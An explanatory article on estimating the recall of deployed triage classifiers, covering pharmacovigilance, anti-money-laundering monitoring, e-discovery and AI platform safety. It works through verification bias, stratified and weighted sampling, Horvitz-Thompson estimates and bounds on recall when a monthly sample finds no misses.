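# Monitoring a deployed AI classifier by monthly blind re-review and by recall on reportable cases

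## What does the classifier decide, and why do its misses go unseen?

A drug company, bank or online service may receive tens of thousands of records a month, far more than its staff can read carefully, so it uses a classifier, a program that scores each record by how likely it is to need attention. People examine the records with high scores. The rest go onto a low-priority pile, and most of them stay there. In a monthly blind re-review, the organisation draws records at random from that pile and gives them to qualified people, who read them without seeing the score or the earlier decision. The organisation uses the results to estimate recall, the share of all the records needing attention that the classifier picked out.

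A second check usually runs alongside it. Occasionally, a case that the classifier set aside comes to light another way, such as through a repeat complaint or a question from the police. The organisation can then count how many of its known reportable cases the classifier flagged when they first came in. Both checks exist because ordinary operation produces plenty of evidence about the records that people examine and almost none about the rest.

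### From record to decision

The classifier gives each incoming record a score. Records that score above a threshold the organisation has set in advance are *flagged records*, and a person examines them and decides what to do. Records below the threshold are *low-priority records*, which get little or no prompt human attention.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such an arrangement for ChatGPT. The company runs classifiers alongside other automated tools, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation or account in context. They may dismiss it, give it low priority, send it for more detailed review or ban the user. A few cases go on to deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

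The classifier decides only who reads each case and how soon. For flagged cases, a person still decides whether the case is reportable. No one reviews the low-priority cases after the classifier sorts them, so its decision about reading order becomes, in practice, the final decision about the case.

Choosing a lower threshold means that staff read more cases and the classifier misses fewer. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, 2025), a report on the use of AI in monitoring medicines for harmful effects, advises that the relative consequences of the two kinds of error should determine the balance. Sometimes staffing determines it instead. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2018) found that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its automated monitoring would generate for investigation. A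 cap like that can raise the effective threshold in a busy month, so that a transaction an investigator would have seen in a quieter month goes unread.

### What counts as reportable

A *reportable case* is a record that a law or written policy requires the organisation to report to an authority or escalate. Which records qualify depends on the trade.

In drug safety, the records are reports of suspected side effects from patients and health professionals. Companies must pass some of these reports to regulators, depending largely on whether the harm was serious. A typical miss is therefore a serious case that the software labelled non-serious. Such errors are likely because most reporting is voluntary and, as CIOMS points out, entries are often incomplete or inconsistent and reporting habits vary between organisations and over time. Makers of medical devices have a similar task with complaints.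 A message about an infusion pump whose alarm did not sound may be among thousands about chargers and packaging.

Banks in the United States must file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN. In its suit over U.S. Bank's conduct, the Justice Department cited thousands of reports that the bank had failed to file on time. A transaction is reportable if it is suspicious, which is a judgement, and the underlying crime may never be proved. ACAMS Today, a trade magazine for anti-money-laundering staff, concedes that even the best data scientist cannot prove that a bank detected all the laundering that passed through it. Recall can therefore only be measured against what a qualified investigator would have reported after reading the record. The same is true to some degree in every field, because experts disagree about borderline cases.

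At AI companies, the duty to report comes partly from law and partly from the company's own rules. OpenAI (2025) states that it reports any attempt by users to upload child sexual abuse material, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children between January and June 2026. That figure covers only what the company found, so nobody could compute recall from it without also knowing how much the company missed.

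Threats of violence fall under the company's own policy, and one case shows how a failure can occur after the classifier has flagged a record. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection identified the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company considered telling the Canadian police, judged that the account did not meet its threshold for referral, and banned it. Van Rootselaar is suspected of killing eight people in British Columbia in early 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reported that the province is now suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police. The dispute concerns the referral rule and the people who applied it. The account had already been flagged, so re-reading low-priority records would not have found it. From here on, *miss*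 means only a reportable case among the low-priority records.

### A month in numbers

Suppose an organisation receives 20,000 records in a month. The classifier flags 1,600, and people examine all 1,600 and confirm 380 as reportable. The remaining 18,400 are low-priority, but they include 20 more reportable cases that the operator doesn't know about. For now, assume that the people examining the flagged records make no mistakes.

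| | Reportable | Not reportable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 380 | 1,220 | 1,600 |
| Low-priority | 20 | 18,380 | 18,400 |
| Total | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

The operator can fill in the top row and the right-hand column. The operator can't work out the 20 or the 18,380 from the process alone, or the 400, because that total includes the 20.

Four measures come out of this table.

- *Prevalence* is the share of all records that are reportable: 400 / 20,000 = 2%.
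- *Precision* is the share of flagged records that are reportable: 380 / 1,600 = 23.75%.
- *Recall*, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of reportable cases that the classifier flagged: 380 / 400 = 95%.
- The *low-priority miss rate* is the share of low-priority records that are reportable: 20 / 18,400 = 0.109%, or one record in 920.

Lawyers call the last of these *elusion* and statisticians call it the false omission rate.

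The list omits accuracy, the share of records classified correctly, because a useless classifier could score higher on it than this one. Accuracy for this month is (380 + 18,380) / 20,000, or 93.8%. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 98%, because 98% of the records are not reportable. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) warn in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* that apparent accuracy can hide how little use a system is in practice when the events of interest are rare.

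The low-priority miss rate has a milder form of the same weakness. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, a survey of how lawyers search large document collections, note that when a large collection has few relevant documents, a search could find none of them and still have low elusion, the equivalent of this miss rate. Here, a classifier that flags nothing has a recall of zero but a miss rate of only 2%, and a manager told that 98% of the low-priority records were rightly set aside might well be satisfied.

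To get from the miss rate to recall, one has to multiply it by the size of the low-priority pile. Write *C* for the confirmed cases among the flagged records, *L* for the number of low-priority records and *m* for the low-priority miss rate. Then

recall = *C* / (*C* + *m* × *L*).

With *C* = 380 and *L* = 18,400, recall is 95% at a miss rate of 0.109%, about 80% at 0.5%, and about 67% at 1%. Because the pile is so large, a difference of less than one percentage point in the miss rate can separate a good classifier from a poor one.

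### Why checking the flagged records never yields recall

Most organisations already check the flagged records carefully, since people read every one of them anyway. This doesn't monitor the classifier as a whole, because it doesn't reveal the cases the classifier failed to flag. In the table below, the figures the operator can see stay fixed (1,600 flagged, 380 confirmed) and only the number of hidden misses changes.

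| Hidden misses | Precision | Low-priority miss rate | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 23.75% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 23.75% | 0.109% | 95% |
| 95 | 23.75% | 0.516% | 80% |
| 380 | 23.75% | 2.065% | 50% |

These four months look identical to the operator. Reading the flagged records more carefully, or having a second person read them, would make the precision figure more accurate but would not distinguish the four rows, because misses enter the formula for recall but not the one for precision.

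The problem gets worse when the classifier changes over time, because precision can improve while recall falls. Suppose that a later month again has 400 reportable cases, but the classifier now flags only 1,200 records, of which people confirm 340. Staff have fewer records to read, and precision has risen from 23.75% to about 28%. But misses have tripled from 20 to 60, and recall has dropped to 85%. The operator sees 40 fewer confirmed cases than before, but would also see a drop like this in a month with fewer reportable cases.

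Test sets can also hide the classifier's misses. One low-effort way to build a test set is to run the classifier on a random batch of records and have experts label everything it highlights. CIOMS recommends this for measuring precision but adds that such sets "are not useful to estimate recall". It also cautions against enriching test sets with known positive cases found through search rules or similar shortcuts. Cases that are easy to find this way tend to be easy for the classifier too, so recall on the enriched set will probably be too high.

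### Verification bias

Medical statisticians faced this problem decades ago. A more reliable procedure, called the reference standard, establishes whether a new diagnostic test is right about who has a disease. But the reference standard may be expensive or invasive, so doctors apply it mostly to patients who tested positive, and the confirmed labels come mainly from them. The resulting error is called *verification bias*, and the classic statement of it is a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

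de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give an example in which the gap is physically unavoidable. Doctors use a type of scan to look for spread of cancer of the oesophagus. They can take a biopsy from a bright spot on the scan. If the scan shows no bright spot, there is nowhere to put the needle, so nobody can confirm a negative result that way. An organisation with a low-priority pile is luckier, since its unread records are still there to be read.

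If the decision to verify a record depends only on the test result, the bias distorts sensitivity (recall) but not the predictive values, which are how often a positive or a negative result is correct. Precision is the positive predictive value, and the low-priority miss rate is one minus the negative predictive value. An organisation can therefore trust the precision it gets from reading flagged records and, within sampling error, the miss rate it gets from a random sample of low-priority ones. But it cannot compute recall by simply pooling all its labels.

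Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that uses the verified records to estimate, for each test result, the share that have the condition. It then applies that share to all records with the same result, verified or not, and computes recall from the completed table. In the constructed month, people have verified all 1,600 flagged records, of which 380 have the condition. Suppose they also read 4,600 low-priority records, a random quarter of the pile, and for simplicity that this sample contains exactly a quarter of the misses, which is 5. The naive calculation uses only the verified labels and gives a recall of 380 / (380 + 5), or 98.7%. The corrected calculation first scales the 5 misses up to 20 and gives 380 / 400, or 95%.

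The scaling is valid only if, among the records with a given result, the ones verified were in effect chosen at random. Suppose that instead of drawing a sample, staff opened 100 low-priority records over the month because a customer rang again or a colleague was uneasy, and 4 of them were reportable. The naive calculation gives a recall of 380 / 384, or 99%. The correction turns 4% of 100 into 4% of 18,400, which is 736 misses, and recall falls to 34%. The first figure is far too high and the second far too low, and the operator cannot tell which is closer. de Groot and colleagues observe that nobody can tell from the data in hand whether unrecorded reasons influenced the choice of whom to verify. An organisation that draws its own random sample avoids this problem because it knows how the records were chosen.

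### Where the practice comes from

The term *elusion* comes from litigation, as does one of the best-known demonstrations that confidence is no guide to recall. In US civil lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute, which for electronic records means searching collections too large to read in full. Oard and Webber describe an early study in which Blair and Maron gave lawyers in a real case a keyword search tool and asked them to keep searching until they were confident they had found 75% of the relevant documents. The researchers then had the same lawyers judge a sample of the documents that the searches had not retrieved. From this, they estimated that the searches had found about 20% of the relevant documents.

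Courts came to endorse sampling later. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, Magistrate Judge Grimm wrote that the only prudent way to test a keyword search was to "perform some appropriate sampling". It then became standard practice to draw a final sample after the search, often from the discarded documents, but the parties did not always use it to estimate the quantity that mattered. The protocol in one prominent case, *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, set 75% recall as the acceptable level and apparently did not require a statement of how uncertain the estimate was. The proposed protocol in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* did include a confidence interval, but for elusion rather than recall. As the formula above shows, a narrow range for elusion can correspond to a very wide range for recall.

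Banks use a similar check, which anti-money-laundering staff call testing "below the line". They investigate some transactions that fell just short of raising an alert, to see whether the threshold should move. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, February 2018) describes such tests at U.S. Bank. They regularly showed that the bank should have filed reports on more than 25% of the tested transactions, and on as many as 80%. Staff responsible for the programme repeatedly asked for more resources and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing.

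Those percentages may not apply to everything below the alert limits, because the U.S. Attorney's Office did not describe the tested transactions as a random sample. If the bank chose them from just under the limits, as one would to adjust a threshold, the rate further down was probably much lower. The bank's later analysis of six months of activity produced 24,179 extra alerts and 2,121 reports, or about one report for every eleven alerts. Such below-threshold testing provides good evidence that a threshold is in the wrong place, but it can't measure recall unless someone also samples the remaining transactions.

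In drug safety, the check grew out of ordinary quality control, in which a second person re-examines part of the finished work. For AI, CIOMS similarly suggests heavy human involvement when a system is new, with experts examining samples of its output, and a gradual reduction as confidence grows. If a program for detecting seriousness starts missing serious cases, one remedy CIOMS suggests is to review every case the program classed as non-serious until someone understands the fault. The advice is sensible, but its success depends on which outputs the experts sample. If they sample only flagged cases, they could see steady precision for a year and reduce their checks because of it, even though recall was falling.

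### Two sources of evidence about misses

An organisation can learn about the classifier's misses in two ways. It can have people read a random sample of low-priority records, which gives *sample-based recall*. Or it can wait for cases to come to light in other ways and calculate *known-case recall*, the share of reportable cases known so far that the classifier flagged at intake.

In the constructed month, known-case recall starts at 100%, because the only known cases are the 380 that the classifier flagged. If 5 of the 20 misses surface later, recall falls to 380 / 385, or 98.7%. It would reach the true 95% only if all 20 surfaced, and some never will, because a patient does not write again or a launderer moves to another bank. A random sample can catch those cases too, but with one reportable record in 920, it may take a great deal of reading to find any.

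A close parallel in medicine is a study of a simple bedside test for elbow fractures. Researchers X-rayed patients who tested positive, but planned to telephone those who tested negative after seven to ten days and X-ray them only if the call raised concern. The study treated the two kinds of follow-up as equivalent. However, 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway, and de Groot and colleagues used them to recalculate the test's reliability in ruling out a fracture, with X-rays alone as the standard. It was lower than the study had reported, and below the 97% that the test's users wanted. Asking whether a patient is still in pain is a weaker check than looking at the bone, and it may also define the injury differently.

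They advise reporting accuracy separately for each standard in such situations, and the same advice applies here. Each miss found in a random sample stands for a known number of misses in the whole pile, which was four for the sample of 4,600. A miss that surfaced because a customer complained stands only for itself, since nobody knows how many similar customers kept quiet. If an organisation adds the two kinds together before scaling up, it will count each miss found through a complaint four times instead of once.

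## How should the month's sample of low-priority records be drawn?

The misses found in a sample can be scaled up to estimate the total only if the organisation knows which records it sampled from and how likely each one was to be drawn. Before anyone reads a record, staff therefore fix the list of eligible records, note which version of the model scored them, have a computer draw from the list using a logged seed, and store each drawn record's chance of selection. They also have to decide how to divide the readings between higher-scoring and lower-scoring records. With 400 readings a month, that choice improves precision less than one might expect.

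### Fixing the list

The list from which a sample is drawn is called the *sampling frame*. Here it should contain every record that arrived during the month and that the classifier did not flag, including records that never got a proper score.

When the software cannot read a scanned letter, or a voicemail has no transcript, the system may return no score or score a blank page as harmless. Nobody will look at these records promptly, so they should be sampled with the low-priority ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. When an item has no risk score, Pinterest gives it a stand-in, such as the day's median, so that it can still be drawn.

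Other records close automatically before the classifier sees them, for example because a rule discards anything that looks like a newsletter. Similarly, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, 2018), Magistrate Judge Gilbert let the parties remove industry newsletters and system files before the search for relevant documents began. His protocol for checking the search then treated the remaining collection as complete. That is tolerable in a lawsuit, where the other side can contest the exclusions. Monthly monitoring usually has no other side, so an organisation that leaves automatically closed records out of the sampling frame should at least say that its recall figure doesn't cover them.

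Duplicates cause a different error. A customer who complains by email and again through a web form creates two records of one case, so the case has two chances of selection and is counted twice in the estimate. Gilbert required the parties to remove exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints before they searched. Follow-up messages on the same case need a separate rule, which staff must also apply to the flagged records, because the classifier has not missed a case if it flagged one record of it and set another aside.

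The last check is to compare the list with the systems that the records came from. Jaundoo (2018), in *Risks and Controls for AML Monitoring Systems*, advises banks to reconcile the number and dollar value of transactions in their source systems with what reached the monitoring software. In his example, a bank loads wire transfers weekly but runs its rules monthly, so a rule may cover only three weeks of wires. In the constructed month, the 1,600 flagged and 18,400 low-priority records should add up to the number the intake systems logged. If those systems logged 20,300, 300 records are missing from the table. At the usual prevalence of 2%, about 6 of them would be reportable, and no sample from the 18,400 could include them.

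The list should also include the score, threshold and model version that applied when each record came in. Re-scoring the records with a later model would show what that model would have done, not what the deployed model did. Ideally, the organisation keeps the same model version for the whole month. If a new version has to go live mid-month, staff can sample the records from before and after the change separately. Otherwise, a single estimate may average a sound model with a faulty one.

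### Drawing records and storing the odds

A computer's random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone with the same seed, the same software and the same list in the same order can repeat the draw. An auditor can therefore confirm that nobody redrew the sample after finding an awkward case in it. Staff need to save the list before they choose the seed, or someone could try different seeds until one produced a sample they liked.

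Bank examiners often select records by risk instead. Under *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from the FFIEC (the council through which US bank regulators set common standards), they consider weaknesses in the monitoring system, higher-risk products and customers, earlier findings, and recent mergers. They document the factors they used and keep a list of the accounts, so others can review the selection. This is a sensible way to look for trouble, but nobody can scale the findings up to the whole bank because each account's chance of selection is unknown.

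That chance is the record's *inclusion probability*. In a simple random sample of 400 from 18,400, it is 1 in 46 for every record. If staff favour some records over others, it varies, and they have to store it at the time of the draw because they may be unable to reconstruct it later. Dobi and colleagues describe a method that works even on a stream of records too large to hold in memory:

1. Give each record a weight *w*, which is larger for records that staff want to draw more often.
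2. Draw a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for the record and compute the key −log(*U*)/*w*. Records with large weights tend to get small keys.
3. Keep the records with the smallest keys, up to the number that reviewers can read.
4. Save the largest key that made it into the sample. If that key is τ, a record's inclusion probability is approximately 1 − exp(−*w*τ).

### From misses found to misses estimated

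Once reviewers have read the sample, the standard way to estimate the total number of misses is the *Horvitz-Thompson estimate*. Each miss in the sample counts as one divided by its inclusion probability π:

estimated misses = sum of 1/π over the misses found.

A miss with a 1 in 46 chance of selection contributes 46 to the estimate when it appears in the sample and nothing when it doesn't, so it contributes one on average. The same is true of every other miss, so the estimate is right on average whatever weights staff chose, provided every record had some chance of selection. If the sampler draws with replacement, so that a record can come up twice, the related Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is also right on average.

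If the simple random sample of 400 contains one miss, the estimated total is 46 misses and estimated recall is 380 / (380 + 46), or 89%. If it contains none, which would happen in about 64% of months like this one, estimated recall is 100%. This design can't give the true recall of 95%, because no sample result produces an estimate between 89% and 100%.

The same arithmetic works when different groups have different sampling rates. In the N.D. Illinois case, Gilbert prescribed sampling 500 documents that the review had found relevant, 500 that a human reviewer had rejected, and 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review. The parties would scale each result by the size of its group. The second group corresponds to cases that the classifier flags and a person then dismisses, some of them wrongly, whereas the constructed month assumes no wrong dismissals.

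Computing the estimate before reviewers have finished the sample can bias it. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules, Liu (2019) points out that reviewers often start with the highest scores, so the videos not yet reviewed tend to have low scores. If staff drew 200 records from a low-score band and reviewers have read only 100, each miss among those 100 must count double. This correction assumes that the unread records in the band are like the read ones. Reportable cases may take longer to confirm, which would make an early estimate too low, and Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

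The classifier's scores can help decide which low-priority records people read, but they shouldn't replace the reading. If the scores were true probabilities, their sum over all the low-priority records would give the expected number of misses without anyone reading a record. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, use a version of this method to decide when lawyers can stop reading, and it did well against the other rules of thumb they tested. They also say that its central assumption, accurate probabilities, rarely holds exactly. That rules it out as the main measure for monitoring, because a reportable case that the classifier confidently scored at 0.0001 adds almost nothing to the total, and cases like that are the reason for sampling.

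### How to divide 400 readings

Misses are probably more common just under the threshold than at the bottom of the pile, so reading every part of the pile at the same rate seems wasteful. Suppose the 1,840 highest-scoring low-priority records (the upper band, a tenth of the pile) hold 15 of the 20 misses, and the other 16,560 (the lower band) hold 5. Staff can draw a separate random sample from each band, a method called *stratified sampling*.

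To compare designs, one can work out the standard error of estimated misses, which is roughly how far the estimate typically lands from the truth. For a band of *N* records holding *M* misses, of which reviewers read *n*, the variance is about *M*(*N* − *M*)/*n*. Add the variances of the bands and take the square root. With 200 readings from each band, the upper band contributes 15 × 1,825 / 200, or 137, and the lower band 5 × 16,555 / 200, or 414. The total is 551, and the standard error is 23.5. (This leaves out a small correction for drawing without replacement, which would take less than half a record off any figure below.)

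| Readings (upper band / lower band) | Standard error if the bands hold 15 and 5 misses | Standard error if they hold 2 and 18 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample, no bands | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| 40 / 360, in proportion to size | 30.2 | 30.3 |
| 200 / 200 | 23.5 | 38.8 |
| 146 / 254, the best split for 15 and 5 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| 300 / 100 | 30.3 | 54.7 |

Dividing the pile into bands barely reduces the standard error by itself (second row). Moving readings into the upper band reduces it modestly, from about 30 to about 23, which is still more than the 20 misses that the organisation is trying to count. Three quarters of the remaining variance in the equal split comes from the lower band, so reading the entire upper band, which would take 1,640 extra readings, would lower the standard error only to about 20.

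The reason is that the sample rarely includes a lower-band miss, but each one it includes adds a lot to the estimate. In the equal split, each upper-band miss in the sample counts as 9.2 misses in the estimate, and each lower-band miss counts as 82.8. The sample includes a lower-band miss in only about 6% of months. In the other 94%, the estimate for that band is zero, even though the band contains 5 misses.

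Banding does have a practical advantage that the standard error doesn't measure. A simple random sample of 400 finds at least one miss in about 36% of months, while the equal split finds one in about 83%. Each miss found is a case that the organisation can report late and study to work out what went wrong. An organisation might reasonably prefer the banded design for this reason alone.

If the guess about where the misses fall is wrong and they follow the size of the bands, with 2 in the upper and 18 in the lower, the equal split does worse than a simple random sample, as the last column shows. This could happen with the kind of problem monitoring is meant to catch, such as a new product whose complaints the classifier scores near zero because the product's name was not in its training data. The evidence for choosing a split will probably have to come from labelled records that predate the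 classifier's launch, because 400 readings a month will locate misses only slowly.

### Tying the chance of selection to the score

Sampling by band gives every record in a band the same chance of selection. Staff could instead base each record's chance on its own score. Liu shows that when the aim is to estimate a share of all records, the best chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the expected violation rate. In the constructed month, the miss rate is 27 times higher in the upper band than in the lower. The square root of 27 is about 5.2, so each upper-band record should be about 5.2 times as likely to be selected as a lower-band one. This gives the table's split of 146 upper-band and 254 lower-band records. Weighting by the miss rate itself gives a split of 300 and 100, which removes the entire advantage over simple random sampling.

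Pinterest's usual setting is more aggressive, multiplying an item's views by its score without the square root. Dobi and colleagues also simulated raising the score to other powers, and results stayed reasonable for powers between about 0.5 and 2, then deteriorated sharply. Liu's rule would correspond to a power of 0.5 if the score were a true probability. But Liu warns that scores seldom are true probabilities, because engineers often train classifiers on data with extra positive examples. An organisation therefore can't expect another's power to give the same result, and would have to try a few settings on its own records.

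Pinterest and Liu both guard against relying too heavily on the score. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score, so even the least suspicious item can be selected. Liu describes a stronger safeguard, which is to draw a fixed share of the sample, between a tenth and a half, without regard to score. If 100 of the 400 monthly readings were drawn this way from the whole low-priority pile, every record would have at least about a 1 in 184 chance of selection, and a single miss could add at most about 184 to the estimate.

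Without such a floor, a design that allocates readings based on its own past results can permanently stop sampling a band. Suppose that past samples found no misses in the lowest band, as would be normal when misses there are so rare. The expected miss rate for that band is then zero, so the formula assigns it no readings, and later misses there can't correct the estimate. Liu mentions this problem in connection with narrow score bands, and cites textbook advice that there is little to gain from using more than about five to ten bands. With broad bands, fewer records also change band when engineers retrain the model.

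Two or three broad bands, with a guaranteed share of the sample for the lowest band, are probably enough for most organisations described here. They capture most of the available gain, and a manager can check the arithmetic by hand.

### Reading only the records just under the threshold

In below-the-line testing, banks draw the whole sample from the upper band, reviewing only transactions that narrowly escaped an alert. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, treats this as equivalent to asking how likely a machine-learning model is to miss suspicious activity (*The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*).

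In the constructed month the two are not equivalent. Suppose reviewers draw all 400 records from the upper band. On average they find three misses, which they scale up to a correct estimate of about 15 for that band. If the organisation then computes recall as 380 / (380 + 15), it gets 96%, which assumes that the other 16,560 records hold no misses. If it applies the upper band's miss rate to the entire pile, it gets 150 misses and a recall of 72%. The first method comes close to the true recall of 95% only because the lower band holds few misses. If that band held 100 misses instead of 5, true recall would be 77%, but the 400 readings would look the same. No weighting can correct this, because the lower-band records had no chance of selection.

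Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, illustrate the same conflict with an extreme example, hypothetical software that ranks every relevant document above every irrelevant one. Reading from the top is then the fastest way to find the relevant documents, but a reader who doesn't know the ranking is perfect would have to read the whole collection to learn how many there are. A random sample can estimate the total from far fewer readings, but it finds few of the relevant documents. Li and Kanoulas therefore sample at random from the ranked list, with higher chances near the top and a known chance for every document.

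Below-the-line testing can still be used to estimate how much extra reading a lower threshold would require. Moving the threshold to the bottom of the upper band would add 1,840 readings and find 15 more cases, or about 123 readings per case, compared with about 4 per case among the flagged records. Some organisations would accept that much reading to find serious injuries but not minor ones.

### A study that sampled its negatives

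Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, used a stratified sample of negatives to estimate recall. They studied detection rules, which raise an alert when a computer log matches a suspicious pattern. Maintainers often add exceptions to these rules to reduce false alarms, and the researchers wrote a fixed test to find every revision that narrowed a rule this way. The test picked out 1,642 of 8,234 revisions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. To estimate how many it missed, they drew 60 revisions that it picked out and 15 from each of four groups of revisions that it did not pick out. One researcher labelled all 120 in shuffled order, seeing the change to the rule but not the maintainer's explanation.

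| Group that the test did not pick out | Revisions | Labelled with a clear verdict | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change to exceptions | 5,861 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewritten, no net change | 354 | 9 | 3 | 118 |
| Exceptions removed | 304 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage widened, with an exception added | 73 | 5 | 1 | 15 |

The researcher confirmed 48 of the 58 clear verdicts among the positives, which implies about 1,359 true positives. With an estimated 133 misses, recall is about 1,359 / (1,359 + 133), or 0.911. The design is broadly sound because it gave the small, doubtful groups enough readings to reveal a weakness. A simple random sample of 60 negatives would have included only about three of the rewrites, where most of the estimated misses were.

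The recall estimate is fragile because 89% of the negatives are in the first group, and only 13 of those were read. If one of the 13 had been a miss, it would have represented about 451 others, and estimated recall would have dropped to about 0.70. Dhananjeyan and U recognise this problem and give a separate interval for each group instead of a single interval for recall.

The labelling has weaknesses too. The only rater was the author who had designed the test, and he discussed 15 of the 120 items with an AI assistant. He left out 27 items that he could not decide. These were more common among the negatives (19 of 54) than among the positives (8 of 66), so omitting them may well have affected recall. The sample originally had 60 positives and 60 negatives, but the researchers corrected the test after drawing it, which moved six items from negative to positive. They also use one of the sampled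 items to illustrate a correction, so the sample is not an entirely fresh test of the final version. An organisation running a monthly check should therefore draw new records after it changes the classifier.

### Languages, sources and severity

A classifier can do badly on one group of records even when its overall recall is 95%. Suppose that 920 of the low-priority records, one in twenty, are in Portuguese. A simple random sample of 400 will include about 20 of them, too few to reveal a problem unless the classifier misses a large share of them. The organisation could instead reserve 100 of its 400 readings for Portuguese records and draw the other 300 from the rest. Each Portuguese miss found would then count as 9.2 misses in the estimated total, and each other miss as about 58. If misses are equally common in both groups, the standard error of that total rises from about 30 to about 33,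 which seems acceptable in exchange for five times as many Portuguese readings.

Pinterest relies instead on one sample for all its segments. For each item drawn, it stores how the views divide by country, part of the app and age of content, so analysts can estimate any segment without a new draw. Estimates are still imprecise for segments with few sampled items, and uneven weights make them less precise. Dobi and colleagues report an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted readings that would give the same precision for something unrelated to the weights. For the 200 / 200 split above it is about 244, so a comparison of languages that has nothing to do with score would be about as precise as if reviewers had read 244 equally weighted records instead of 400.

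Staff should treat the source of a record the same way as its language, particularly when a channel is new or its inputs often fail. Phone transcripts may lose the one word that made a complaint serious, while web forms may require the customer to state it. Severity is harder to sample on, because nobody knows how serious a miss is until someone has read the record. Staff can only sample on what the record showed at intake, such as a ticked box for hospitalisation, the type of device or the size of a transfer, but they can still report severity afterwards. In the N.D. Illinois case, Gilbert declined to judge the adequacy of a search by its recall figure alone, and asked the parties to consider how new and important the missed documents were.

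Reserving readings for every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four languages, three sources, three levels of apparent severity and two score bands make 72 cells, with five or six readings in each. A more workable design draws a core sample from all low-priority records every month and adds a quota for a different group each month, such as Portuguese records one month and phone transcripts the next. A Portuguese record could then enter through either draw. If its chance was 1 in 60 in the core sample and 1 in 10 in the quota, and the draws were independent, the inclusion probability to store is 1 − (59/60 × 9/10), or 11.5%.

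## How many records must be re-read, and what recall does the result support?

In the constructed month, a random sample of 400 low-priority records usually contains either no misses or one. A sample with no misses shows only that recall is above about 73%. An organisation needs about 1,300 readings with no misses to show that recall is above 90%, or several thousand readings over a year if it allows for a few misses. The arithmetic below assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and, unless noted, ignores the small correction for drawing from a finite pile.

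### From misses found to recall

To get sample-based recall, staff put the sampled miss rate into the recall formula given earlier. If reviewers read *n* of the *L* low-priority records and find *x* misses, and staff have confirmed *C* flagged cases, then

sample-based recall = *C* / (*C* + *L* × *x*/*n*).

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, derive the same estimator for software that searches hospital records for patients with a given condition. Clinicians check every patient the software flags and a random sample of the others, as is done here.

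With 400 readings, each miss found represents 46 misses, so finding two gives an estimated recall of 81% and finding three gives 73%. Averaged over all the samples staff could draw from this month's records, the estimate is about 95.5%, slightly above the true recall of 95%. The bias can be much larger. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example with small samples in which true recall is 25% and the estimate averages 31%.

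A classifier can have a low miss rate and still have poor recall. The classifier that flags nothing is the extreme case, with a 2% miss rate and zero recall. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn lawyers not to read a 3% miss rate as 97% recall, and they give an example in which the miss rate is 5% and recall is 55%.

Lilith Bat-Leah's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which lawyers have set aside 100,000 documents unread. They sample 383 of them and find 5 that they should have handed over, so between about 0.4% and 3% of the pile is probably relevant, or 400 to 3,000 documents. If the lawyers had already found 30,000 relevant documents, recall is between 91% and 99%. If they had found only 4,000, the same sample puts recall between 57% and 91%, so they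 could have missed almost half of the relevant documents. The sample alone can't distinguish these two cases, because recall also depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers had already found.

### When the sample contains no misses

A sample with no misses gives an estimated recall of 100%, which is not credible. It is more useful to calculate the highest miss rate that could plausibly produce such a sample. If the miss rate is *m*, the chance of finding no misses in 400 records is about (1 − *m*)^400, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 0.75%. The *rule of three* approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of records read.

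A miss rate of 0.75% would mean 138 misses among 18,400 records, so recall would be 380 / (380 + 138), or 73%. This is the 95% lower bound on recall, which means that a classifier with a recall of 73% or worse would produce a clean sample in at most about one month in twenty. It doesn't mean that recall has a 95% chance of being above 73%.

Tang and colleagues use an exact version that allows for the finite pile. At the same 5% risk of error, it gives an upper bound of 135 misses instead of 138, which hardly matters. However, they report a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% risk at this end. That raises the bound to 167 misses and lowers the recall the result supports to 69%. An organisation should choose one convention in advance and state it, since otherwise it could raise its reported recall by four points by switching.

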